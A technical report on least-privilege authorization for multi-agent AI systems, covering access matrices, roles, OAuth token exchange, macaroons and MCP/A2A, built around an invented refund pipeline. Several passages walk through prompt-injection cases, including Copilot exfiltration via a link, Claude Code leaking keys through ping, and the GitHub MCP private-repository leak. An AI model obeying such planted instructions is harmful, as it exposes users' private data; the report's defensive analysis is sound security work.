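# Least-privilege authorization for multi-agent AI systems: roles, per-process grants, publish-subscribe permissions and default-deny policies

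## Permissions, roles and the example used throughout

Authorization determines which operations a person or program may perform on which resources. It comes after authentication, which establishes who is making the request. Engineers developed much of its vocabulary in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and each needed protection from the others' mistakes and malice. The same problem now arises in systems of AI agents that hand work to one another. Each running program needs some authority to do its job, but extra authority increases the damage a bug or an attacker can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a process holds only the permissions its task requires. Most of the work in applying the principle is determining what those permissions are and enforcing them.

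### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own produces only text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that acts for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The user states a task in plain language. The model then writes a tool call, which is a request to run some tool with some arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input (its context), and the model writes the next call. In the paper's example, a user wants a text file summarizing information about an event from recent emails, so the agent has to search the mailbox, fetch messages and write to the disk. Because the model only requests these actions and other software carries them out, each request can be checked before it runs.

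In a single-agent system, one agent deals with the user and makes all the tool calls, while a multi-agent system divides this work among several agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) models each agent as a language model with tools and a memory, and treats tool calls and messages between agents as different kinds of event. Dividing the work improves security only if the permissions are divided too, so that an agent that reads web pages, for example, can't move money. *CAPMAS* (2026) warns that if every narrow-purpose agent inherits the user's full privileges, a false output from any one of them can expose every service in the system. "Process" here means one running agent or service, the smallest unit that can hold its own credential.

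Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues analyze a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which an attacker sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot for a summary, the prompt directed it to look for sensitive information and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The attacker did not need the victim's password because Copilot could already read the victim's mail. A compromised process is one whose actions an attacker can steer, whether by prompt injection or through stolen code or credentials.

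### Principals, permissions and the access matrix

A principal is an identity about which a system makes access decisions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. One person can have more than one principal. For example, someone responsible for valuable data might use a second principal, with no access to that data, for everyday work. The concept applies fairly easily to agents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies three principals in a coding assistant: the user who approves requests, the assistant that executes them and a second model that reviews them.

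A permission allows one operation on one resource. A grant is the policy decision that gives a principal one or more permissions, and a role is a named set of permissions that every principal assigned to it may use. A principal presents a credential (a key, token or certificate) to prove its identity or exercise its permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish authorization from tool access in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, pointing out that the list of available tools shows what an agent can invoke, while authorization governs what it may do with them.

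Lampson's *Protection* (1971) arranges permissions in a table now called the access matrix. Each row represents a party that acts (a "domain" in Lampson's paper, a process in this report), and each column represents a resource to protect. The cell A[i, j] holds the set of operations that process i may perform on resource j. The system allows operation x exactly when x is in that set, so an empty cell means no access.

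Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole grid. They can store each row with its process as a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit certain operations on one object. Or they can store each column with its resource as an access control list, which names the principals that may use that resource. Both forms can record the same permissions. Capability lists make it quick to find everything one process may do, which an investigator wants to know after a break-in. Access control lists make it quick to find every principal that may use one resource.

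The matrix is of little use if one process can impersonate another. In Lampson's idealized system, processes share nothing and communicate only by messages, and the system prevents impersonation by putting the sender's number at the front of every message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot change the first number.

### The refund example

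The following system is an invented example with fixed numbers. Six processes handle customers' refund requests. They communicate by publish-subscribe, in which senders post messages to named topics, receivers register for the topics they want, and a server called the broker delivers the messages.

The intake process turns a customer's complaint into a ticket and publishes it to the topic `tickets`. The planner reads the ticket, works out which facts are missing and publishes assignments to `tasks.web` and `tasks.records`. The web researcher checks public pages, such as a courier's tracking page, and publishes its findings to `notes.web`. The records researcher looks up the order in the company's files and publishes its findings to `notes.records`. The planner reads both sets of notes and publishes a proposed refund to `proposals`. The approver reviews each proposal and publishes the ones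 it accepts to `approvals`, where the payer reads them and sends the money.

In Lampson's layout this gives 6 × 7 = 42 cells, each of which can hold publish, subscribe, both or neither. With a separate cell for each operation the matrix has 6 × 7 × 2 = 84 cells. The refund work needs 14 of them, which the table marks P for publish and S for subscribe:

| Process | tickets | tasks.web | tasks.records | notes.web | notes.records | proposals | approvals |
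|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intake | P | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| planner | S | P | P | S | S | P | – |
| web researcher | – | S | – | P | – | – | – |
| records researcher | – | – | S | – | P | – | – |
| approver | – | – | – | – | – | S | P |
| payer | – | – | – | – | – | – | S |

Every topic has one publisher and one subscriber, which makes 14 permissions. The planner has six of them, but none on `approvals`, the topic on which the payer acts. The web researcher has only two, which suits a process that mostly reads text written by strangers. An administrator could put all 14 permissions into one role and assign it to all six processes. That would be quicker to write, but it would give every process every permission, filling all 84 cells.

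Keeping the approver separate from the payer is an example of separation of duty, the rule that no single principal may hold or use two specified permissions together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bank, where a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone. If the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve one, compensating the client requires both of them.

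The matrix's 84 cells don't include permissions on other resources, such as those the records researcher needs to query a database and the payer needs to use a payment service. They also don't restrict what a message contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which least privilege must be defined: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Permission to publish to `proposals` doesn't limit the arguments, so the same cell allows a proposal for $40 and one for $40,000.

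### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to the matrix. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They meant this mainly to limit damage from accidents or errors, so it is useful even when nobody is attacking. They added that it shortens investigations. If a false approval turns up in `approvals`, the table shows which process to examine first.

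Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give the payer its subscription to `approvals`, no refunds go out, customers complain, and someone fixes the rule. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, and the administrator forgets to forbid the web researcher from publishing to `approvals`, refunds go out as usual and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

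A refusal can still hurt the person whose task it stops. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly halts the exchange, and the user loses the deposit. A human tenant could have negotiated, or accepted the intrusion to save the money. The case for refusing by default still holds, because it concerns rules that somebody forgot to write, but a refusal does more harm halfway through a task than at the start.

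Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up and recovery as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that checks an agent's accesses.

Chen and colleagues found that Plan mode in OpenCode, a coding agent, bars the main agent from ordinary file editing but still lets it edit files by running shell commands. Of the 599 security-relevant outcomes they listed, OpenCode could bring about the same 537 in Plan mode as in its unrestricted Build mode. Gemini CLI, a comparable tool, removes the shell in its Plan mode, and the number falls from 552 in the default mode to 76 in Plan mode.

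Organizations struggled with least privilege before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis that found cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and test software automatically), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Someone can at least work out what a script does by reading its code.

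### Why agents make the principles harder to apply

An agent has no such code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast it with an Android app, which a developer builds for a fixed set of purposes and whose permissions can therefore be listed in advance. An agent's purposes depend on each request. In their example, a user of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open issue 745 and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, and its context now contains page text that an outsider may have planted. Clearing the context before deriving a new policy is secure but discards useful work. If the context is kept, the page text could influence the new policy.

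The plan matters as much as the request. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent that has to produce a report. It can process a set of approved records locally, or it can fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, although the first plan does without them. "What the task requires" therefore has no single value until something fixes the plan. They propose to hold the permissions steady and choose the plan to fit. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g to quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π uses, and G the permissions already granted. The agent then looks for

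π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If it finds none, it can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a reduced result or seek clarification.

The refund system avoids part of this difficulty. Its planner may ask different questions for each ticket, but the route from ticket to payment stays the same, so the 14 permissions do too. The remaining uncertainty is at the level of the tools, for example about which customer records the records researcher should be able to open for a particular ticket.

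Agents are valuable because they can improvise, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Christodorescu and colleagues report that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. They identify a breach of least privilege in six of the 11 real attacks they discuss. In one of the six, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the domain-name lookups that `ping` performs.

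The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model in the same form. An operating system can stop data written by an attacker from running as a program by marking a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. A language model has no equivalent, and the user's request, a tool's manual and the text of a web page all enter one context. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a ban on following instructions found in data would not solve the problem, because an agent learns to use a tool by following its documentation. Even a model that ignored every planted command could pass a bad argument to a tool after reading a misleading example.

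Zhou and Zhang limit each source to what it has the authority to decide. A trusted directory may supply the address of Alice, a recipient the user has already permitted. A retrieved document may contain a request to copy in Bob, but that would widen the grant, and being in the context doesn't give the document the authority to do so. Something other than the model has to enforce this limit. Bhatia and Neuman describe a broad consensus that a model should not authorize its own actions, and trace the idea to the reference monitor of the 1970s, a trusted component through which all access must pass. They regard the principle as settled but note that the recent agent systems built on it lack independent validation. Practice seems to lag behind the principle, as *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) concludes that agent frameworks still rely on the model, the least trustworthy component, to control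 authority.

In the refund system, a web page might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to announce that the refund is approved. The web researcher's model may well follow it. If the enforcement point checks each message against the table, it finds no P for the web researcher under `approvals` and refuses the message. It would still let the web researcher publish a false statement about the parcel to `notes.web`, because publishing there is the web researcher's job.

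## Whose authority an agent uses: its own identity, a user's or a shared credential

A process can have a narrow grant only if it has its own credential. To refuse the web researcher's message to `approvals`, the enforcement point must be able to identify the web researcher as the sender. If all six processes connect to the broker with the same password, the broker treats them as a single principal that needs all 14 permissions, and the web researcher can use the 12 it doesn't need.

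An agent can present a credential it shares with other agents, the credential of the user it works for, or one of its own.

| | Shared credential | User's own credential | Separate identity for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the resource sees | One principal for the whole group | The user | The agent, and also the user if the token names both |
| What the log records | Some member of the group acted | The user acted | Which agent acted, and for whom if the token names both |
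| What revocation stops | Every agent in the group | Everything that relies on that credential | That agent alone |

### How the arrangements differ in practice

A shared credential takes the least work to set up, since an administrator creates one key and copies it into six configuration files. But suppose the order database's log shows that the refund system read 300 unrelated orders overnight. The log records only the shared account, so an investigator needs other evidence to find the process responsible, and revoking the key stops all refunds. A shared role causes less trouble, because processes with the same permissions can still have different credentials.

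Separate credentials can also lose their value partway through a call. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, programs called MCP servers provide the tools. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes "token passthrough", in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. The server may then be unable to tell its clients apart, and the service that receives the token may log the wrong party. MCP forbids this practice. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and to use a separate token when it calls another service.

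When an agent uses the user's own credential, the log identifies an accountable person, and the agent can't exceed that person's permissions. But it can use all of them, and the resource can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This also weakens separation of duty. If the approver and the payer both run on a finance manager's token, the finance manager appears to the payment service to have both approved and paid the refund. Some systems keep the credential away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, in which an intermediary holds the reusable credential and makes requests for the agent within the limits of a session. An injected instruction then can't make the agent reveal the credential, although it can still make the agent ask the intermediary to act.

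Giving each agent its own identity takes more administration. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a service that automates part of this by registering each agent with the company's identity provider, the system that already signs employees in. This works less well across companies, because someone must register every agent with every partner. A proposed standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, lets an agent use a web address as its identifier and publish its public keys there. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an early draft, has agents sign every request, so that a resource can manage access by the agent's identity alone. A verified identity shows where an agent comes from, but the resource's owner still has to decide whether to trust the agent.

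One of these identities may also cover more than one process. If two copies of the records researcher run at once under one registration, they effectively share a credential. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that, for programs on a user's own computer, a metadata document can prove control of a web domain but not which local process is receiving the authorization. The 14 permissions in the refund table can be enforced only if each row has its own credential, and an operator who wants to revoke one running copy needs a credential for each copy.

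### One delegated call, step by step

An agent's own identity doesn't settle whose data it may read. The customer who complains about a parcel has no access to the company's order database, so the records researcher can't borrow the customer's authority. Suppose instead that a support clerk is responsible for the ticket, and the records researcher needs to read order 1182 for her. OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access to a service on a user's behalf, can carry both identities:

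1. The clerk signs in to the company's identity provider and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The records researcher authenticates with its own credential, for example by signing a message with its private key.
3. The records researcher sends both proofs to the authorization server, the component that issues access tokens. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) calls the clerk's token the subject token and the agent's token the actor token. If policy allows this agent to act for this clerk, the server issues a new token whose `sub` field names the clerk and whose `act` field names the agent.
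4. The request also specifies what the new token should permit. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as `orders:read`, which might cover every order. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) allow a structured description instead: the action is `read`, the location is the order database and the identifier is `1182`.
5. The order database checks that the authorization server signed the token, that the token is meant for this database and that it hasn't expired. It compares the request with the action and order in the token, applies its own rules about the clerk and the agent, and records both names.

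Token Exchange also permits impersonation, its term for using a token that names only the user. Such a token would identify the clerk to the database but would not show that an agent was using the clerk's authority.

AGNTCY gives an example of a fuller token, for an agent that wants to restart a payments service. It names the user, the agent now acting and another agent in the chain, along with one action, one service and the task the permission covers. It also identifies a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it holds. Without that proof, anyone who stole the token could use it, as they can with an ordinary access token. AGNTCY doesn't yet issue such tokens. Its present service checks each call against a list of tools that the agent may use, with the option of asking a person first.

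When one agent delegates to another, Token Exchange nests the earlier agents inside the `act` field. The resource is supposed to base its decision on the user and the current agent, and to treat the earlier agents as information only. So if the planner must not read orders, the resource won't refuse the records researcher's token just because it lists the planner as an earlier agent. The authorization server has to apply any such limit when it issues the token.

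### The intersection rule

A token that names both parties makes it possible to apply both parties' limits. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system at Microsoft that attaches a "compound identity" to each operation. It consists of a token from the user who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and the execution context, such as the incident under investigation. If U is the set of permissions the user has, A the set the agent's limits allow, and C the set the context allows, then the effective permissions are

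E = U ∩ A ∩ C.

In an example with invented numbers, the clerk may read and edit the company's 5,000 European orders, which gives her 10,000 permissions. The records researcher agent may read all 20,000 of the company's orders but edit none, which gives it 20,000. The ticket concerns only order 1182, so the context allows at most two permissions, to read that order and to edit it. If the order is European, the intersection contains only the permission to read it. If the order is American, the intersection is empty and the database refuses the request, even though the agent could read the same order for a clerk who may read American orders.

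The Microsoft system runs a series of checks on each request, any of which can block it. It first validates the user's token and the agent's identity, then checks that the caller belongs to a permitted group. Next it checks the tool, the tool's specific function, and the values passed to that function. The last check covers the context and might allow an action only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. Most refusals came from the check on values. Malik and colleagues point out that without this check, an agent allowed to "query devices" could map the entire network.

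Microsoft reports that its system had no unauthorized changes in eight months and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These figures are self-reported, and some are hard to reconcile, since the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day and a later table lists 450 agent operations. The system also bars agents from changing core infrastructure directly, so they must hand such work to fixed, pre-approved workflows. That ban may have done as much as the compound identity to prevent unauthorized changes.

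The rule causes problems when no user is present. The Microsoft design requires the user to have an active session, which is a problem when an incident occurs at night. The operator of a refund system that works through tickets overnight would likewise have to let some processes act on their own authority, dropping U from the formula. The rule doesn't guarantee separation of duty either. If the approver and the payer act for the same manager, both calls can pass unless another rule requires different people. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't fully cover cases where one agent's output becomes another's input. Each call gets its own intersection, but the planner's permissions don't shrink when it reads a misleading note from the web researcher.

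### Passing on less authority, never more

An agent may need to give a sub-agent part of its authority without going back to the authorization server. Attenuation lets the agent pass on less authority than it has, but never more. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, enforce this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash, or HMAC, turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key.

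Suppose the records researcher holds a macaroon for the order database and starts a helper to read order 1182. The database created the macaroon from a secret key K and an identifier id, with the signature

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

The records researcher adds a condition, c₁, that the order number must be 1182. It then uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

It adds a second condition, c₂, that the operation must be a read, and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The helper receives id, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To remove the second condition, it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. But it can add a third condition and pass a narrower macaroon to a helper of its own. The database has K, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with the signature it received, and check that the request meets every condition.

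Recent agent systems build on the same idea. Zhou and Zhang report that AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific invocations, while *CAPMAS* selects a scope based on the task's meaning and then narrows it with Macaroons. They point out that a model may select the scope. The cryptography stops a sub-agent from widening the scope it received, but if the model chose "all orders" when the task needed only one, the sub-agent gets a valid token for all of them.

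Attenuation also applies to each token separately. A helper that receives one token from the records researcher and another from the payer can use both, so it may hold a combination of permissions that neither of them had. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists as an open problem how agents can delegate to one another without a chain holding more permissions than any member could hold alone.

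### What MCP and A2A leave to the deployer

Many of these mechanisms are optional or absent in the two protocols agents commonly use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on July 28. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow rules based on OAuth. Servers that run locally and communicate with the agent through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Local servers that start from the same environment can easily end up with the same credentials.

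For HTTP, MCP is fairly strict about where a token works. The client must name the server for which it wants the token, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other, so a token for the order database doesn't work at the payment service. MCP is much less specific about how much a token permits. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol guidance justifies this fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client rarely knows which scopes it needs, and that the user and the authorization server can still reduce the request. It also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this and doesn't tell clients which scopes a request needs, they will ask for every scope it offers.

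Tokens also tend to accumulate scopes. When a client lacks a scope, it should request the new one together with those it requested before. An agent that first reads files and later has to write one will usually end up with a token for both, even if it never needs to read again. This spares the user repeated consent screens, and there is strong pressure to reduce them further. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes collecting the scopes for a whole workflow into a single authorization. For the refund work, that would mean requesting permission to pay at the start, before anyone knew whether a refund was due.

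The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent ask another to do something. Version 1.0, from March 2026, requires an authorization check on every operation but leaves the rules for that check to each agent's developer. An agent can stop mid-task and report that it needs authorization, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents to a person. AGNTCY shows that the protocol specifies little about the answer to that request. The working draft does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it, though it warns developers not to assume that one approval covers later messages on the same task.

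Narrow rules are also hard to write for A2A because its messages have no field for the operation. The receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text such as "Restart payments-api in production", whereas an MCP call names the tool, so an enforcement point can look it up. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The receiver could use the declaration only to narrow the sender's existing permissions, since otherwise a sender could gain authority by claiming it.

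Deployers can leave out some of the available token checks. In NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit*, the settings for an A2A server require a token issuer and the location of its public keys, but the scopes and the intended recipient are optional. An operator who fills in only the required settings will know that a token is genuine, but may not know whether it was meant for this agent or this kind of work.

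### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* what can happen when an agent works with a user's broad credential. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, which agents can use through its MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one that contained instructions for an AI agent and then, as the account's owner, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

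The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The application asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The server's code worked as intended. The agent could reach private data because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

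*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* quantifies the excess authority, using the server's August 2026 release. A classic personal access token, an older kind of GitHub credential, has a `repo` scope that covers every repository the user can access. With such a token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools on that repository. For a user with access to 25 repositories, those are two of the roughly 1,000 combinations of tool and repository that the token allows.

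The attack needed a way to read the private repositories and a way to write to the public one. A fine-grained token that granted only read access, and only to the public repository, would have removed both. Under the intersection rule, the user could have kept the same broad permissions, because the agent would have been limited to reading and the task to one repository. The planted text could still have distorted the summary, but the salary would have stayed private.

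A separate identity would have prevented the leak only if it also had a narrower grant. GitHub lets an organization register an agent as an app and issue it tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. An app with write access to everything would have leaked the same data, although the log would have named the app instead of the user. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule it enforces with its own product. That rule would also have stopped the leak, and it would still let the agent write to the repository it is working on.

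The narrow token is harder to manage because the permissions the agent needs change with each request. If the user next asks it to fix a failing build, it needs permission to change code, and someone has to decide what the new grant should contain.

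## How roles are designed and why their members share authority

An administrator who writes a separate grant for every process has to work out what each one needs. A role reduces that work because the administrator decides once what a kind of process may do, and every process with the role gets the same permissions. This also gives some processes more authority than they need, because a role can't give one member less than another.

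### The formal model

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes access control for companies and civilian agencies, where the organization usually owns the data and employees only work with it. A hospital doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but may not pass that permission to a nurse. The model has three rules: a user can perform an operation only through an active role, the user must be authorized to take that role, and the role must be authorized for the operation. Each rule is a necessary condition, so a system can add further limits, such as blocking some operations for a trainee in the supervisor role.

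Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built the idea up in stages. Their base model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and two relations:

UA ⊆ U × R, which records the roles each user has, and

PA ⊆ P × R, which records the permissions each role carries.

It also has sessions. A session belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of their roles in it. The permissions available in session s are the union of those carried by the active roles:

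⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r active in s.

Sandhu and colleagues treat a user as a human being but mention that the concept could include autonomous agents. In the refund system, the six processes are the users, and giving the web researcher a role adds one pair to UA.

Sessions help people follow least privilege because someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive until they need it. The base model leaves that choice to the user, which guards against mistakes, but an attacker who steers an agent can have it activate every role it has. Sessions protect against a compromised process only if something other than the agent controls which roles are active.

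Role hierarchies and constraints are optional extensions of the base model. In a hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one, as a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider and more. This saves work when roles overlap, but the two researchers in the refund system have no topic permissions in common, so a junior role beneath them would be empty. Constraints rule out certain assignments. They can make two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can have both, or limit how many members a role may have. A role limited to one member is effectively a per-process grant. The model has since become a formal standard, INCITS 359, which NIST, the US standards agency, lists in its 2012 revision.

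Agent software also uses the word "role" to mean a part the model is told to play. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, describes each agent with a backstory and a role such as "Researcher", but that description doesn't limit what the agent can do. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) noted that CrewAI could restrict an agent's tools for each task but did not yet have role-based access control.

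### Counting excess authority in the refund system

Let N(i) be the set of permissions that process i needs. If every member of role r is to do its job, the role must carry at least the union of its members' needs:

P(r) = ⋃ N(i), taken over every process i in r.

Each member then holds all of P(r). The excess authority of the system is the number of permissions held minus the number needed, summed over the processes:

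X = Σ ( |P(r(i))| − |N(i)| ), where r(i) is the role of process i.

Suppose an administrator groups the six processes by the kind of work they do. The front role covers intake and the planner, the researcher role covers both researchers, and the finance role covers the approver and the payer.

| Role | Members | Permissions in the role | Held by its members | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
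| front | intake, planner | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| researcher | web researcher, records researcher | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| finance | approver, payer | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 processes | 14 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

The processes hold twice as many permissions as they need. If all six shared a single role, each would hold 14 permissions, for a total of 84, which is 70 more than they need. The broker could still reject unknown clients, but there would effectively be no access control among the six processes.

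Suppose hidden text on a courier's page takes over the web researcher. If the agent has only its own two permissions, it can publish false statements only to `notes.web`, where the planner can treat them with caution. The researcher role also lets it publish to `notes.records`, where it might falsely report that order 1182 cost $900 and never arrived. The planner has little reason to doubt that message, since everything on that topic normally comes from the company's own files.

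The finance role lets the payer publish to `approvals`, the topic from which it takes its instructions. A compromised payer that can use the payment service may be able to send money without approval, but an auditor who compared payments with approvals would notice that an approval was missing. With the finance role, the payer can publish an approval for a refund that nobody proposed and then pay it, so the payments and approvals will match.

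The count helps find excess authority, but these examples also show that it is a poor measure of danger, so someone still has to check which permissions it includes. The finance role has the smallest excess, only three permissions, but one of them lets the payer forge approvals. Another lets the approver read back its own approvals, which does little harm. Any division of the six processes into three pairs gives the same total of 28, because each of the 14 permissions is needed by one process and held by two. If an administrator paired the web researcher with the approver, intake with the payer, and the planner with the records researcher, the total would still be 28, but a line of text on a courier's page could then lead directly to a payment.

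### What an administrator gains

In a system this small, using roles requires more entries than granting permissions directly. The administrator can write 14 direct grants, while three roles require 6 assignments of processes to roles and 14 assignments of permissions to roles, for a total of 20.

Roles reduce the number of entries when many processes do the same work. Suppose the company runs 50 copies of the records researcher, each with its own credential. Direct grants would take 50 × 2 = 100 entries, while a role for these copies alone would take 50 + 2 = 52. In general, n processes that need the same k permissions take nk entries without a role and n + k with one. If the copies later need a third permission, the administrator changes the role once instead of changing 50 grants. Because all 50 need the same topics, the role gives none of them permission on a topic it doesn't need. However,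 a permission added to the role by mistake also reaches all 50 copies at once.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's main argument for roles was staff turnover. A job's duties change slowly, but the people who do it come and go, so an administrator can add new employees to an existing role and remove departing employees from all their roles. For an organization with high turnover, they considered roles "the only logical choice". Processes come and go much faster than employees. If the company replaces its planner with a new version that has its own credential, the administrator can assign the new version to a planner role instead of making six separate grants, and can remove the old version from the role just as easily.

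Roles also let an organization divide administrative power. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organizations, which found it desirable to let some administrators add and remove a role's members but not create roles or change a role's permissions. Assigning a member usually takes less technical skill than designing a role. In an agent system, the software that starts new processes could have this limited power. It could put a new copy of the records researcher into the existing role, but it couldn't give the copy a permission that the role lacks.

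Roles also make review easier, provided an administrator can list a role's permissions about as easily as its members. Sandhu and colleagues use this as a test of whether something is really a role. Unix groups tend to fail it, because finding a group's members means reading two files, while finding its permissions generally means searching the entire file system. Del Rosario and colleagues add that a system can log each action against the role that allowed it. They recommend using roles as an upper limit, with a narrower set of tools for each step.

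### Role explosion and role mining

An administrator can reduce excess authority by making roles smaller, but then there are more of them. *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes a "role explosion", in which a large organization needs thousands of roles because permissions depend on changing circumstances such as the time of day. In the paper's worst case, n yes-or-no attributes require 2ⁿ roles, one for each combination. If access to an order depended on whether it was European, whether it was worth more than $500 and whether the customer had complained before, there could be 8 roles, and with ten such attributes there could be 1,024.

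*Role Explosion*, documentation from the identity-management software maker Evolveum, describes two ways to limit the number of roles. One is to deliberately make roles broader than necessary and accept the loss of security. The other is to give a role a parameter, so that a single "Teller" role takes the branch from the employee's profile and replaces separate roles for each branch, such as "London teller".

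An organization that already has thousands of individual permissions can try to extract roles from them, which is known as role mining. It starts with a list of pairs (u, p), each recording that user u has permission p. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) defines the task as finding at most r roles such that u has p in the original list if and only if u has some role that carries p. The list can be drawn as a graph, with users on the left, permissions on the right and a line for each pair. A role is then a block of users and permissions in which every user connects to every permission, and the aim is to cover all the lines with as few blocks as possible.

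Vaidya, Atluri and Guo formally defined the problem in 2007. According to *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024), they proved that finding the smallest set of roles is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve an older problem already known to be NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

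In *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*, Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008) found the minimum number of roles for nine real data sets, each in under 30 minutes on an ordinary PC. Their largest case had 3,485 users and 10,127 permissions and needed 398 roles, but about four-fifths of those roles had only one user. Another case, with 10,021 users and 277 permissions, needed 276 roles, almost one for each permission. The biggest obstacle in practice was that customers would not adopt roles they couldn't understand.

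Role mining on the refund system produces six roles, one for each process, because no two processes need the same permission. These roles remove all the excess permissions, but they are just per-process grants with names. Ene and colleagues made the same point about their harder cases, in which roles added a layer of complexity without making access easier to manage.

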